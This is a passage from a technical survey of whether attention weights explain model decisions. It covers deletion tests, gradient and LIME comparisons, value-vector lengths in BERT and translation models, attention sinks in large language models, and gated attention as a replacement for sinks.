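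Recent papers still use attention to explain single outputs. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention weights over sentences to explain which laws a model considers relevant to a court case. It cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one, and tests the weights by removing the sentences with the largest weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keeping only positive gradients. In the LSTM classifier above, the gradient of θ · c with respect to αₜ is the token value sₜ, so when sₜ is positive, the product includes it, while a plain heatmap leaves it out.

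The newest evidence on language models is mixed in quality but broadly agrees with the 2019 experiments. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of passage inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. The comparison covers 36 matched runs and averages attention across the heads of a single layer, so another layer or an individual head might have predicted the effect. Researchers also still have no agreed test to settle such cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

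## Deleting the words that attention marks as important

Jain and Wallace rearranged attention weights but left every word in the text. A more direct way to check a heatmap is to remove the items with the largest weights and see whether the output changes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reasoned that if the largest weights mark the reasons for a decision, removing a few of those items should be enough to change it.

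### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and graded reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp on five- or ten-point scales. To remove an item, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the attention output would shrink in a way it never does in training. The hidden states stay the same, so information about a removed word can still reach the output through the hidden states of neighbouring words. The experiment therefore checks only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, which is a lower standard than ranking the words correctly.

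Some of the classifiers apply attention twice, first to the words of each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors. For these classifiers, Serrano and Smith removed whole sentences. The table shows how often removing one sentence changed the predicted class in the models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Sentences per text | Sentence with the largest weight | Random other sentence |
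|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Deleting the sentence with the largest weight changes the predicted class two to five times as often as deleting a random one, so the weights contain some information about importance. But in at least 85% of texts, the class stays the same without that sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often point to the same class and any one of them is enough. This is the same problem as with "dull" and "boring", so a single deletion can't show whether the heatmap was right.

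They therefore removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed, and compared four removal orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. None of these orders is certain to find the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, and trying every set would take far too long. But if another order regularly needs fewer removals than the attention order, attention weights are not the best guide to what the decision depends on.

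Removing words in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than removing them in random order, and ordering them by gradient took fewer still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these models, the gradient order needed fewer removals on over half of the test texts. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight usually improved the results slightly further.

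The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. When a recurrent encoder had processed the whole text, the class changed only after a surprisingly large share of the words had been removed, whatever the order of removal. It changed after far fewer deletions with an encoder that lets each hidden state draw only on the two nearest words on either side, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as the gradient or better. Similarly, in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention weights agreed most closely with gradients when the model used an averaging encoder. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

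### Why the gradient needs fewer removals

The token values from the previous section help to explain these results. With two classes, the output depends only on their weighted average, s̄ = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ. Removing token j and rescaling the other weights lowers this average by

αⱼ(sⱼ − s̄) / (1 − αⱼ)

The effect of deleting a token depends on its attention weight and on how far its value lies above the average. A heatmap shows only the weight. The gradient with respect to the weight is the token's value times a factor that is the same for all tokens, so multiplying the gradient by the weight takes both the value and the weight into account.

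In an invented example, a classifier decides whether a restaurant review is a complaint, and positive token values count towards "complaint". The attention-weighted average of the token values is 0.55, which gives a 0.63 probability that the review is a complaint.

| Word | Weight | Token value | Weight × value | Probability of "complaint" without the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.96 |
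| horrible | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| service | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.66 |

If we delete words in order of attention weight, "good" goes first, which makes the classifier more certain that the review is a complaint. The decision changes only once we also delete "horrible". If we use the gradient instead, "horrible" goes first, and that one deletion changes the decision. In a long text, deleting by attention removes both words that support the decision and words that oppose it, so the average of the remaining words may hardly change. Deleting by gradient removes the supporting words and leaves the opposing ones.

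The gradient also has a weakness when only one word is removed, because the word with the highest token value may have an attention weight close to zero. This fits another of Serrano and Smith's results. In 14 of their 24 models, removing the item with the largest gradient changed the decision less often than removing the item with the largest attention weight. In all 24, removing the item with the largest product of gradient and attention weight changed the decision more often than removing the item with the largest attention weight.

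### Words that count against the output

Because softmax makes every weight positive, an attention weight can't show whether a word supported the output or opposed it. In the example, the darkest cell of the heatmap is over "good", so a reader would think the word helped lead the classifier to label the text a complaint. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a real case. The classifier labelled a Yelp review negative, and the attention weights could not distinguish "good service" from "horrible garbage".

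Their test applies to any method that gives each token a score w. It takes the token x* with the largest score, ignoring signs, replaces or removes it, and measures the change in the probability of the original prediction ŷ:

ΔC = P(ŷ | text) − P(ŷ | text without x*)

The method violates faithfulness on this text if w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so they violate faithfulness whenever deleting the most attended token makes the model more confident. In the complaint example, ΔC is 0.63 − 0.96 = −0.33, which is a violation.

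Liu and colleagues applied the test to recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, mostly on text, and to two Transformers that answer questions about pictures. The table gives the share of violations.

| Explanation | Recurrent and convolutional models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Input × its gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
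| Attention weight × its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the Transformers, attention weights are barely better than random scores. This result may not apply to text, because the weights come only from the last attention layer and neither Transformer is a pure language model.

The test also ignores the size of a violation. A rise of 0.001 in the model's confidence after a token is removed counts as much as a rise of 0.5. A token with almost no effect would therefore produce a violation about half the time, so a high violation rate can mean either that attention marks words that oppose the prediction or that it marks irrelevant ones.

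Attention weights seem both to miss whether a word supports or opposes the prediction and to pick out the wrong words. On Yelp reviews, attention weights had a violation rate of 31%, and multiplying them by the gradient reduced it to 2%. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign gave 16%, and multiplying by only its size gave 15%. Scores that use only the size are never negative, so they can't mark a word as opposing the prediction. They presumably halved the violations by selecting words with larger effects. On news articles, the size alone helped more than the sign alone, with rates of 7% and 18% compared with 28% for attention. Liu and colleagues emphasise the missing sign, but judging by their figures, choosing the wrong word seems to be at least as large a part of the problem.

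### Attention, gradients and deletion in one formula

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) compared the methods by calculation for a Transformer with a single attention layer followed directly by a linear output layer. The model classifies a text as positive if its output f is above zero. The only query that affects the output is q, the query of a special token added to the text for classification.

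Suppose that there is one head. Let eₜ be the input vector of token t, vₜ its value vector, kₜ its key and d the length of a key. The output layer multiplies the attention output by a learned vector w, so the token value is sₜ = w · vₜ, and s̄ is again the weighted average. The gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derive can then be written as

∇f = αₜ [a + b(sₜ − s̄)/√d], with a = Wᵥᵀw and b = Wₖᵀq

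where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that turn input vectors into values and keys. The vectors a and b are the same for every token. The term with a is the effect of changing what the token contributes. The term with b is the effect of changing its key, and so its weight. More weight on a token raises the output only if the token's value is above average, which is why the difference sₜ − s̄ from the deletion formula appears again.

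The whole expression is multiplied by αₜ, so gradients and attention weights tend to agree to some extent in this model. But the gradient also depends on w, and the attention weight does not. Taking the dot product of the gradient with eₜ gives a common explanation score called gradient times input:

αₜ [sₜ + (sₜ − s̄)(q · kₜ)/√d]

This score can be negative, and it starts from the product of weight and token value that worked well in the removal experiments.

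Lopardo and colleagues did the same for LIME, a widely used method based on deletion. LIME replaces many random selections of words with a placeholder for unknown words, records the outputs, and fits a linear function that predicts the output from which words are present. The coefficient of each word is its explanation. For long texts without repeated words, the coefficient of the word at position t is approximately

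(3/2)(αₜsₜ − αₜ′sₜ′)

where sₜ′ is the placeholder's token value at that position and αₜ′ is the weight it would have there in a text made up only of placeholders. LIME therefore measures weight times value as well, relative to the placeholder. If the output layer ignores a token's value vector, sₜ is zero and the token's attention weight drops out of the formula, however large it is.

Lopardo and colleagues see this as an advantage over a heatmap, and it is if we want to know what a token contributes. But in the first section's example, deleting "dull" had a large effect through its weight alone. The approximation does not cover such cases because it assumes that every token's share of the weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

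In one example, a sentiment model received the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Attention gave "popular" the highest weight. Only LIME and gradient times input marked "questionable" as counting towards a negative prediction.

The formulas explain why the methods disagree, but they hold for one layer without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Input times gradient has clear advantages in that simple model, but in the deeper Transformers that Liu and colleagues tested, it had the wrong sign in 50.1% of cases, more often than attention.

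### Language models compared with chance

The evidence so far comes mostly from small classifiers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They reversed the usual procedure by keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removing the rest. With s for the model's score for its prediction, the share that survives is

(s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

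In one example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a score of 0.78, an empty text has 0.50, and the two words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone have 0.72. The two words therefore produce 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%.

A high share means little if any two words would give a similar share. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of the same size and calculated the percentage that the explanation beat, called the win rate. An explanation no better than chance has a win rate of 50%. They also removed the other tokens in two ways. Deletion closes the gaps, and infill fills them with tokens from other texts, excluding words that would reveal an answer.

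The table shows the win rates of attention, first with deletion and then with infill.

| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
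| Qwen 2.5-7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention is above 50% with both kinds of removal in 21 of the 28 combinations and above 60% with both in 11. It does best on long reviews and on inference. It is below 50% with both in four combinations, including GPT-2 on long reviews, where random words preserve the prediction better than the most attended ones.

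With deletion, attention also has a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of the 28 combinations, the opposite of what Serrano and Smith found. The experiments are hard to compare because one removed the top items, the other kept them, and the models have little in common. But the gradient clearly fails on some of the language models. For a review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient in Llama 3.1-8B selected the word "a", which beat none of the random sets.

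The ranking of the methods can depend on whether the experimenter deletes words or replaces them (infill). When Llama 3.2-3B judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 86.4% and the gradient 83.7% with deletion. With infill, attention fell to 42.6%, while the gradient barely changed, at 83.4%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and infill and treating the difference as uncertainty about the explanation.

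For sentiment in six other languages, attention's win rates range from 12.0% (DeepSeek in German, with infill) to 82.7% (Qwen in German, with deletion). Some of these figures vary between analyses. GPT-2's win rate in French is 15.8% in the main results but 49.0% in a separate analysis that also kept 20% of the tokens. GPT-2's win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts on short English reviews.

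Even when attention beats chance on average, a particular heatmap may be unreliable. In BERT, an older Transformer for classifying text, attention beat the random sets by a statistically significant margin in 33.2% of long reviews and in none of the short ones. The experiments with language models averaged attention over all layers and heads, so individual heads might do better. A good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for another, because developers can train a model so that its attention weights do not show the words it relies on.

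### Shifting attention without changing the text

Deleting words changes the text as well as the attention, but Dangal and Shakya's experiment from the first section changed only the attention. They added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the average weight of these tokens by 16–24% but brought no overall improvement.

The shift was smaller than the percentages suggest. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B from 0.0112 to 0.0139. A change this small might barely affect the output even if attention weights accurately reflected importance. It is also doubtful that the change in attention caused the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The largest reported loss, 5.03 percentage points, occurred with a constant of 0.1, the smallest one tried, which multiplies a token's weight relative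 to other words by only 1.11. If the change in attention had caused the harm, larger constants should have done more damage.

A retrieval task in the same paper gives better evidence that average attention can fail to reflect how well a model uses information. The model reads four facts about people with invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of the facts. A trial succeeds if the model ranks the right name above the other three. In OPT-1.3B, the success rate rose from 36% when the fact was ten tokens back to 84% when it was 80 tokens back. Yet the average weight on a token 80 positions back was 82% lower than on one five positions back. A few heads that find the right name could explain this, since an average over all heads would hide them. The distances between the facts also changed with the distance to the cue, which may have made the task easier.

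OPT-1.3B's attention falls more slowly with distance than LLaMA-3.2-1B's, and OPT-1.3B also retrieves more names. We would expect this if attention mattered, so the comparison between models doesn't support the same conclusion, although Dangal and Shakya argue that it does.

### Texts the model has never seen

In any deletion experiment, the output may change because the text is unnatural rather than because important words are missing, as the first section noted. Serrano and Smith reduced this problem by removing hidden states instead of words and rescaling the remaining attention weights. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing a token.

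This choice can greatly change the result. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted tokens with placeholders in GPT-2, attention's win rate on short reviews fell from 59.8% to about 13%. They attribute the drop to degenerate outputs, because language models of this type do not learn to handle placeholders.

One remedy, F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025), fine-tunes the model on damaged inputs before the test so that it gets used to missing words. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a different model from the one in use, and that the fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset. They leave the model unchanged and rely on comparison with the random sets, whose deletion also damages the text.

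A comparison with ERASER, an older benchmark that measures only how far the prediction falls, shows why the random-set control is useful. In 120 comparisons involving steps of written reasoning instead of single words, the two approaches disagreed 53 times. In 49 of these cases, the explanation did well on ERASER but not against the random sets. For one model with 70 billion parameters, removing the supposedly important steps produced a score of 0.95 out of 1, but the explanation beat only 19% of the random sets, so removing almost any steps would have done similar damage.

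The control is imperfect because the random sets match the explanation in size but may not leave an equally natural text. "Gorgeous seductive" reads more like a review than "a witty" does, and it might preserve the prediction partly for that reason.

The most thorough reply is to include missing words in the original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model that learns to reconstruct texts in which a special token hides anything from none to all of the words. The model learns to treat this token as missing information, so hiding a word to test its importance gives it a familiar kind of input. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This solution doesn't help with the many models that already exist. Training also hides words at random, whereas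 a deletion test may hide all the most informative words at once, a pattern that would have been rare in training.

### Whether highlighted inputs help people

Even a faithful map is of little use if people learn nothing from it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations helped 180 people with no background in machine learning predict which pictures a network would classify correctly. The participants were in nine groups, and all of them first saw how the network classified photographs of birds. One group saw only the classifications. Each of the other eight also saw one type of explanation, which in five groups was a map of the important parts of the picture.

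The groups with maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation did help. One described the concepts that influenced the network, such as stripes, and the other showed what change to the picture would have led to a different answer. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

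The experiment cannot support the full claim in the title. The network, VGG-16, has no attention weights, and the maps came from gradients, deletion and similar methods. One of these was LIME, which Lopardo and colleagues consider more informative than attention. The study is therefore evidence against explaining a model to people by highlighting important inputs, whatever the source of the scores. If the result also holds for text, a heatmap with more faithful scores would still not help most readers predict when the model is wrong.

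## Tokens that receive large weights and contribute little

An attention weight multiplies a vector, and if that vector is short enough, even the token with the largest weight in a row adds almost nothing to the output. In the classifiers of the last two sections, an output layer directly followed attention, so a single number, the token's value, could express what each weight multiplied. A Transformer head passes its output to many later computations, so no such number exists. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector each token contributes.

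### Weight times length

A head forms a weighted sum of value vectors, and the layer multiplies this sum by an output matrix Wₒ. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the output is

y = α₁f(x₁) + … + αₙf(xₙ), with f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

Here Wᵥ and bᵥ are the learned matrix and vector that produce the values. Each token j adds one vector, αⱼf(xⱼ), to the output. The length of this vector is the weight αⱼ multiplied by the length of f(xⱼ). A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A token with a quarter of that weight, 0.2, and a transformed vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

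Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much these lengths vary in BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and was trained to fill in hidden words. They used 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) averaged 22% of the mean, so for most tokens the weight is a fair guide to the contribution. But in the head with the greatest spread, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The input vectors varied by only 12%, so most of the variation comes from the matrices.

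### The separator token in BERT

BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and others found in 2019 that many heads put very large weights on these separators. They suggested that a head does this when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so the head must still put weight on some token, and the separator is always available. The weights alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because the head could instead be copying a lot of information from the separator.

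The lengths support Clark's suggestion. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators, the classification token, full stops and commas generally contribute little despite their large weights. They also computed the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector, where −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Token | Rank correlation of weight and length |
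|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator thus tends to get its largest weights where its vector is shortest, and the short vector largely cancels the large weight. Ordinary words show almost no such relation between weight and vector length. A heatmap of BERT's attention is therefore most misleading for a few kinds of token, and readers can learn to distrust the weights it shows for them.

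Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT discounts frequent words through length and not through weight. Without the special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28, so the weights seem to contribute to the discount too. In either case, a heatmap of the weights mostly hides the discount.

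### Word alignment, one step off

Kobayashi and colleagues next turned to word alignment, which researchers had used to judge the heatmaps of recurrent translation models. They trained a Transformer to translate from German to English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight and, separately, the one with the longest contribution vector.

They judged these links by the alignment error rate, the measure that Ghader and Monz used. A perfect alignment scores 0%. Suppose human annotators marked 10 links as sure and 2 more as possible, and a method draws 10 links, 7 of them sure and 1 only possible. Sure links also count as possible, so the error rate is 1 − (7 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 25%.

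The table gives the error rate of the best layer, averaged over five training runs, with two alignment tools for comparison.

| Method | Aligned with the output word | Aligned with the input word |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Longest contribution | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| fast-align | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| GIZA++ | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Lengths do better than weights in both columns, mainly because the token that marks the end of the German sentence often has a large weight and a short vector. The pattern was the same in a model with eight heads per layer instead of four.

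The difference between the columns is larger than the difference between weights and lengths. At each step, the decoder receives the previous English word and predicts the next one. For example, it receives "a" and outputs "student", so one row of the heatmap belongs to both words. The largest weight in this row is on "ein" ("a") in the early layers and on "Schüler" ("student") in the later layers. Presumably the decoder's vector mainly represents the input word at first and comes to represent the next word as it passes through the layers. If we label the rows of an early layer with the output words, every link is one word off.

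The layer with the longest contributions has an error rate of 25.0% when its rows are labelled with the input word and 83.0% when they are labelled with the output word, although the weights and vectors are identical. Kobayashi and colleagues left the poor result for later work to explain, but a layer whose attention follows the input word would produce this contrast. Some earlier reports that attention in Transformers aligns words badly may therefore reflect how the rows were labelled.

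For explaining a prediction, the output word is the relevant one, even though alignment with the input word has a lower error rate. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, object that alignment with the input word shows how well the decoder matches a word it already has to its source, but reveals less about which German words influence the next English word. The input word is also easier to compare with the annotators' alignments, because the decoder always receives the correct English words during the test but may predict a different word from the one the annotators aligned. With the output word, even the lengths give an error rate above 40%.

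### A token that turns down the source sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined where the errors fell, using the same data and kind of model. With the output word, 60.6% of the errors in the best layer were links to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark, compared with 38.7% with the input word. They also found that the end-of-sentence token had value vectors of almost zero length in every head.

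A short calculation shows what a large weight on such a token does. Let α₀ be its weight and v₀ its value vector. Let v̄ be the average of the other value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The attention output is then

c = α₀v₀ + (1 − α₀)v̄ ≈ (1 − α₀)v̄

A larger weight α₀ on the end-of-sentence token reduces how much the German sentence contributes to c. When α₀ = 0.9, c includes only a tenth of v̄. The residual connection adds c to the vector that represents the English words so far, so when c is small, the prediction depends mostly on those words.

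To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the vectors of the German words, then to those of the preceding English words, and measured how much the probability of the next English word fluctuated in each case. When predicting "gentlemen" after "ladies and", the decoder relied heavily on the English words and put large weights on the final tokens. It predicted the first of the three fragments of the name "Burtone" almost entirely from the German sentence, but for the later fragments it also used the earlier ones.

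Over the whole test set, they counted how often a word's attention weight on the final tokens exceeded 0.5.

| English word | Share with most weight on the final tokens |
|---|---|
| Preposition | 49.1% |
| Particle | 33.9% |
| Noun | 24.0% |
| Verb | 12.4% |
| Determiner | 9.4% |
| Number | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verb | 4.5% |

The high figure for prepositions makes sense because the preceding English word often determines the preposition, as in "thanking Mr Burtone for". Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude more broadly that function words are the most likely to draw on the English context, but determiners and auxiliary verbs, which are also function words, are near the bottom of the table.

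The heatmap fails as an alignment, but it shows how much of the source sentence the decoder uses at each step. The evidence for this reading is good but incomplete. The calculation leaves little doubt about what happens inside one layer, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà show the noise measurements for only one sentence, and they did not test whether moving the weight away from the final tokens changes the translation. Another layer could still supply the German words that this one leaves out.

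Chance also affects which token has the near-zero vectors. In four of five training runs it was the end-of-sentence token, and in the fifth it was the final punctuation mark. A reader who ignores only the end-of-sentence token would misread the fifth model. Error rates also varied between runs when Kobayashi and colleagues took alignments from the single head with the longest contributions. Four runs gave error rates between 23.6% and 25.7%, and the fifth gave 77.5%.

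Ferrando and Costa-jussà also set the weights on both final tokens to zero before picking the German word with the largest weight. The error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3% with the output word, and from 29.8% to 23.5% with the input word. Both rates are lower than those obtained from lengths. Lengths seem to have improved the alignment mostly by discounting a couple of tokens, and to add little to the comparison between ordinary words. This fits the BERT results, where weight and length were almost unrelated for ordinary words. The lower error rates also mean that the largest remaining weight still tends to fall on the right German word, even when the remaining weights have a small total.

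### The first token in language models

Large language models show the same pattern. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that all layers of Llama-2-7B above the lowest two put heavy attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. They called such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation resembles Clark's for BERT, except that the surplus weight goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it.

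Researchers came across attention sinks while trying to run models on endless text. Storing the keys and values of every token takes too much memory, so an obvious solution is to keep only the most recent ones. The table shows how this affected Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

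| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needs some tokens at the start of the text, but which ones hardly matters. Keeping only recent tokens harms some models more than others. For Falcon-7B, it raised perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9.

A token can contribute almost nothing and still be indispensable, as the formula for c implies. If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector near zero, the attention output is about 0.2v̄. If we delete the sink, softmax divides its weight among the other tokens and the output becomes v̄, which is five times as long. The deletion therefore has a large effect, because heads that had added very little now add much more. Deleting "dull" in the first section's example likewise changed an output to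 which "dull" contributed nothing.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. It was 77.0% in GPT2-XL, 97.5% in Mistral-7B and 99.0% in LLaMA3-8B. In LLaMA3-8B, it was still 91.2% when the input was random tokens. The first token's key and value vectors in that model are much shorter than those of other tokens, but its scores are high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

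Gu and colleagues also trained small models of about 60 million parameters to find out what produces a sink. When they gave each head an additional learned key whose value vector was always zero, that key became the sink in 73.3% of heads and the first token in none. The models predicted text as well as they did without the key. The researchers then replaced the zero vector with fixed vectors of increasing length. With one such vector at its greatest length, the additional key was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 25.9%. Training therefore puts surplus weight on a token whose value vector is short or can become short. This evidence is stronger than a correlation between weight and length, because only the length changed.

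### Why sinks form

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to 1, removing this requirement should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models with one billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they made these weights sum to 1 in a smaller model, the sinks returned.

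Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ask what sinks are good for. In Llama 3.1 405B, the first token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt. Each attention layer mixes the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. They propose that sinks limit this mixing, because a head that attends to the sink leaves the vectors almost unchanged. To test this, they replaced one word in a text with a similar one, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the change through the layers of Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that begins the text. This result is weaker than it looks, because removing the sink from a model that learned to use it also disrupts the model in other ways, as the perplexity of 5,158 shows.

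They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, a sink with the shortest value vector of all. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues more generally that a head can switch itself off selectively only if the sink's value vector is near zero and the queries select the sink at the right moments. A sink with the same weight at every step would only shrink the head's output by a constant factor.

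The explanations based on softmax and on mixing are compatible, but researchers disagree about long texts. Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts and report seeing this in their own training runs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with seven billion parameters and found only a small increase, from 42.1% to 46.0% of heads, when the maximum length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens. When they trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13.0%, and from position 2,048 onwards, to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. The mixing account does not easily explain this result, since the models trained only on later predictions had just as many tokens and layers to mix.

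Another candidate cause of the sink is massive activations, the very large values that often appear in a few channels of the first token's hidden state. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a single channel of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B removed these values and lowered the token's share of attention in the next block from about 0.89 to 0.46. Massive activations therefore help to produce the sink in that model, but they are not necessary in general. When Sun and colleagues changed how their model normalises vectors, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, yet 42.0% of heads still had a sink.

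### Replacing the sink with a gate

If a sink is an improvised volume control, a model with a proper one should not need it. The Qwen team at Alibaba tested this by adding a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies part of a computation. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, apply it to the output Y of each head:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the hidden state of the token that is attending, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the logistic function. In the element-wise version, every dimension of a head's output has its own gate. The gate acts after the head has combined the tokens, so it can scale a dimension down but can't change which tokens that dimension draws on, as a separate softmax for each dimension could.

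They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and compared several kinds of gate.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per dimension | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| One per dimension, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| One per dimension, applied to the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
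| One per dimension, the same for every text | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| One per dimension, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative. Its gate can't close, and the sink remains almost unchanged, which is what we would expect if the sink serves to switch heads off. The gate on the values depends on the token that receives attention, so it can't switch a head off for one query and leave it on for another. A gate shared by all heads can't switch off just one of them.

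A single gate per head removes nearly as much of the sink as a gate for every dimension, with 1.6 million additional parameters instead of 201 million. Gating each dimension improves perplexity slightly more. The extra parameters alone don't explain the better perplexity, because a model that used 201 million of them for more heads reached only 5.953. The gate that is the same for every text also improved perplexity somewhat, so part of the improvement has nothing to do with sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to the non-linear step that any such gate adds between two matrix multiplications.

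Later work has mostly confirmed these results. Sun and colleagues found that a gate per dimension lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, and a gate per head lowered it to 6.4%. With gates that did not depend on the input, the share stayed above 41%. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead includes learned sinks, so real tokens no longer have to serve as sinks. In the experiments in *A Unified View*, capping all activations at 100 made training fail in a model with neither a gate nor learned sinks, whereas a model with a gate could be trained with a cap of 10 and performed only slightly worse.

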